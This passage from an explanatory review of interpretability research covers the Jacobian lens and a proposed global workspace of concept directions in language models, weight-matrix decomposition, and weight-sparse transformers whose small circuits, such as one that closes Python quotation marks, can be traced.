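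Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is informative only when combined with assumptions about how models encode variables. One response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations, because the model's own components read the stream through linear weights. This limits the problem but doesn't remove it, as the example with two coordinates shows. Testing the map on new kinds of prompt helps, because a map that has only learned the answers should generalise poorly. Repeating the test on a model with random weights shows how much of the agreement the map can produce by itself.

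Dictionary features have an advantage here because an SAE learns its directions independently of the hypothesis being tested. An experimenter who swaps a feature can therefore choose little besides which feature to swap. This is partly why the Texas and California swap is persuasive.

### A part of the stream that serves many tasks

Most of the methods above are designed to find parts with narrow jobs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) instead reports a set of directions that the model uses in the same way across many different tasks. The work was mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience in which specialised processes share information through a common store.

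Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives one direction per layer for each token in the vocabulary. It starts from the effect of a tiny change in the stream at layer $\ell$ on the final layer, at the same position or a later one, and averages this over positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying by the matrix that turns the stream into token scores gives a direction for each token. The direction for "spider" is the one in which a small push most raises the score for "spider", averaged over contexts. Only about 25 of these directions are active above chance at any position. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space component" for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can rebuild. This component accounts for at most 10% of the variance.

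The averaging favours directions with general effects. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens's response to a direction $v$ is the product of three factors:

$$\|Jv\|=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect, $\rho_\tau$ is how steady the effect is across later positions, and $\rho_c$ is how consistent it is across contexts. A direction with values of 2, 0.5 and 0.1 has a response of 0.1. A direction with values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 has a response of about 0.4, although its average effect is only a quarter as large. None of these factors measures variance, so it is unsurprising that the J-space explains so little of it. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether these directions form a workspace.

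The lens therefore partly selects for directions that have consistent effects on the output. Experiments are more informative when they test uses that the lens doesn't select for. In one, the model is asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction is active in the middle layers. Swapping its value with that of the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

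Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the animal to find the number. If the "spider" direction had worked only because it overlaps with the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also derived a direction for each hidden concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They split this direction into its J-space component, which carried about 10–15% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space component gave the predicted answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest gave it 28% of the time, and only 6% when they held the concept's J-space values at normal. Most of the variance associated with a concept therefore contributes little to this kind of reasoning, which is another reason not to judge a mode by its size.

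To test whether many operations read the same direction, researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent. Each answer changed to the one for China. Across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, this kind of swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They failed most often when the original concept was only weakly active, so the model may represent some concepts in a form that no single token's direction captures.

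One experiment tested whether a model uses a representation whenever it is active. The model read a Spanish passage and then did one of several tasks. The direction for "Spanish" was active about equally often in all of them. Swapping it for the "French" direction changed the model's answer when it was asked which language the passage was in. When it was asked to name a famous author in that language, the swap changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The swap had almost no effect on the model's ability to continue the passage in fluent Spanish or to notice a sentence in another language. Results were similar across eight passages. Judging by activations alone, the direction would have seemed to play the same role in every task.

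Removing the ten most active directions at each position, across a band of layers, had similarly uneven effects. The team spared the directions of tokens that the model was likely to output next, so that the removal wouldn't simply block the answer. Performance barely fell on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a text. Heavy removal cut accuracy to near zero on questions that required an unstated intermediate step, and pushed performance on translation and summarisation well below that of Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its reasoning, which would reduce the need to hold intermediate results in the stream.

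These directions have an identifiable role, which is to represent a concept in a form that many later operations can use. They would still fail the usual test of specificity, because removing them harms many unrelated tasks. But general damage to the model is a poor explanation for that harm, because the model can still do other tasks after the removal.

The weights provide separate evidence about what reads and carries these directions. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next MLP block and measured the size of its output. In the middle layers, lens directions produced about ten times as much output as random directions, while directions written by single neurons produced no more than random ones. This test is only a rough guide, since an MLP block normally receives many signals at once.

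They also identified the 1% of attention heads in these layers that best preserve lens directions when moving them between positions. With those heads switched off, 67% of the most active lens tokens stayed the same at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% after switching off random heads. The model's next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions. But when the team planted a concept in the stream and asked the model to name it, switching off these heads cut the success rate from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads caused no such drop. These heads therefore carry content that the model needs to report a concept, but they have little effect on ordinary prediction.

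Only a small fraction of SAE features point along the J-space, and the rest are mostly for syntax and bookkeeping. In some layers, MLP blocks amplify the best-aligned SAE features even more than they amplify the lens directions, which suggests that the lens only approximates whatever the model uses. An SAE may therefore contain parts of this shared store, mixed with many features that serve other functions.

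Gurnee and colleagues found out more about what reads these directions than about what writes them. They haven't identified the mechanism that brings a concept into the J-space, can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space, and don't know how it depends on model size. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model, but a post titled *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failed replication on the much smaller GPT-2. A different method gives some support for the importance of the middle layers. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that removing middle-layer heads that combine information hurt reasoning more than removing random heads.

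### Decomposing the weights

Every method so far infers roles from activations, although the weights determine what the model computes. A few researchers try to split the weights themselves into parts with separate jobs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. The pieces add up to the original matrix, whereas a transcoder is a new network that approximates the original network.

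A matrix has many such decompositions. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&1.2\\1.2&1.2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-1.2\\-1.2&1.8\end{pmatrix}$$

If each input is either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, the first decomposition needs only one piece per input, while the second always needs both. The method selects the first because it is designed to find decompositions in which only a few pieces matter on any input.

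To decide which pieces matter, a small network gives each one an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 on each input. Training then multiplies the piece by

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays intact. A piece with importance 0 can take any strength from nothing to full. The model's output must stay the same throughout, while a penalty keeps the importances low. A piece counts as unimportant only if the output survives its removal in many random combinations with others, which guards against backups that hide its role.

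Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, but those tests don't establish that the method works on a large language model. The decomposition also depends on the data. If the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ always appeared together, a single piece could handle both, just as an SAE merges two features that never appear apart.

### Training models with sparse weights

Researchers can also train a model to be easier to trace, rather than analyzing one that is already trained, an approach Barez and colleagues class as interpretability by design. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on computer code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron then reads from and writes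 to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so there are few connections to follow.

For each of a set of simple tasks, they searched for the smallest group of parts that could still do it, with everything else fixed at its average value. One task is to close a string in Python with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has a short chain of steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP block combine signals from the opening mark. One responds to any quotation mark, and the other distinguishes single marks from double ones.
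2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark.
3. The same head copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Both neurons respond to quotation marks, so a label based on their activity might hardly separate them, but the attention head uses their signals differently. One determines where the head attends, and the other determines what it transmits. The circuit works when the rest of the model is switched off, and the model fails at the task when these few connections are removed. Because the analysis doesn't require frozen attention, the circuit also includes the step that determines where the head attends, which attribution graphs leave out.

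Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction loss. But sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, so the method can't yet produce anything close to a leading model. An ordinary model might also use a different circuit to close its quotation marks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues therefore trained linear maps between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. In early tests, changing a variable in the sparse model and carrying the change across the map altered the dense model's behaviour in the expected direction. As with any learned alignment, it is unclear how much of the match comes from the map itself.
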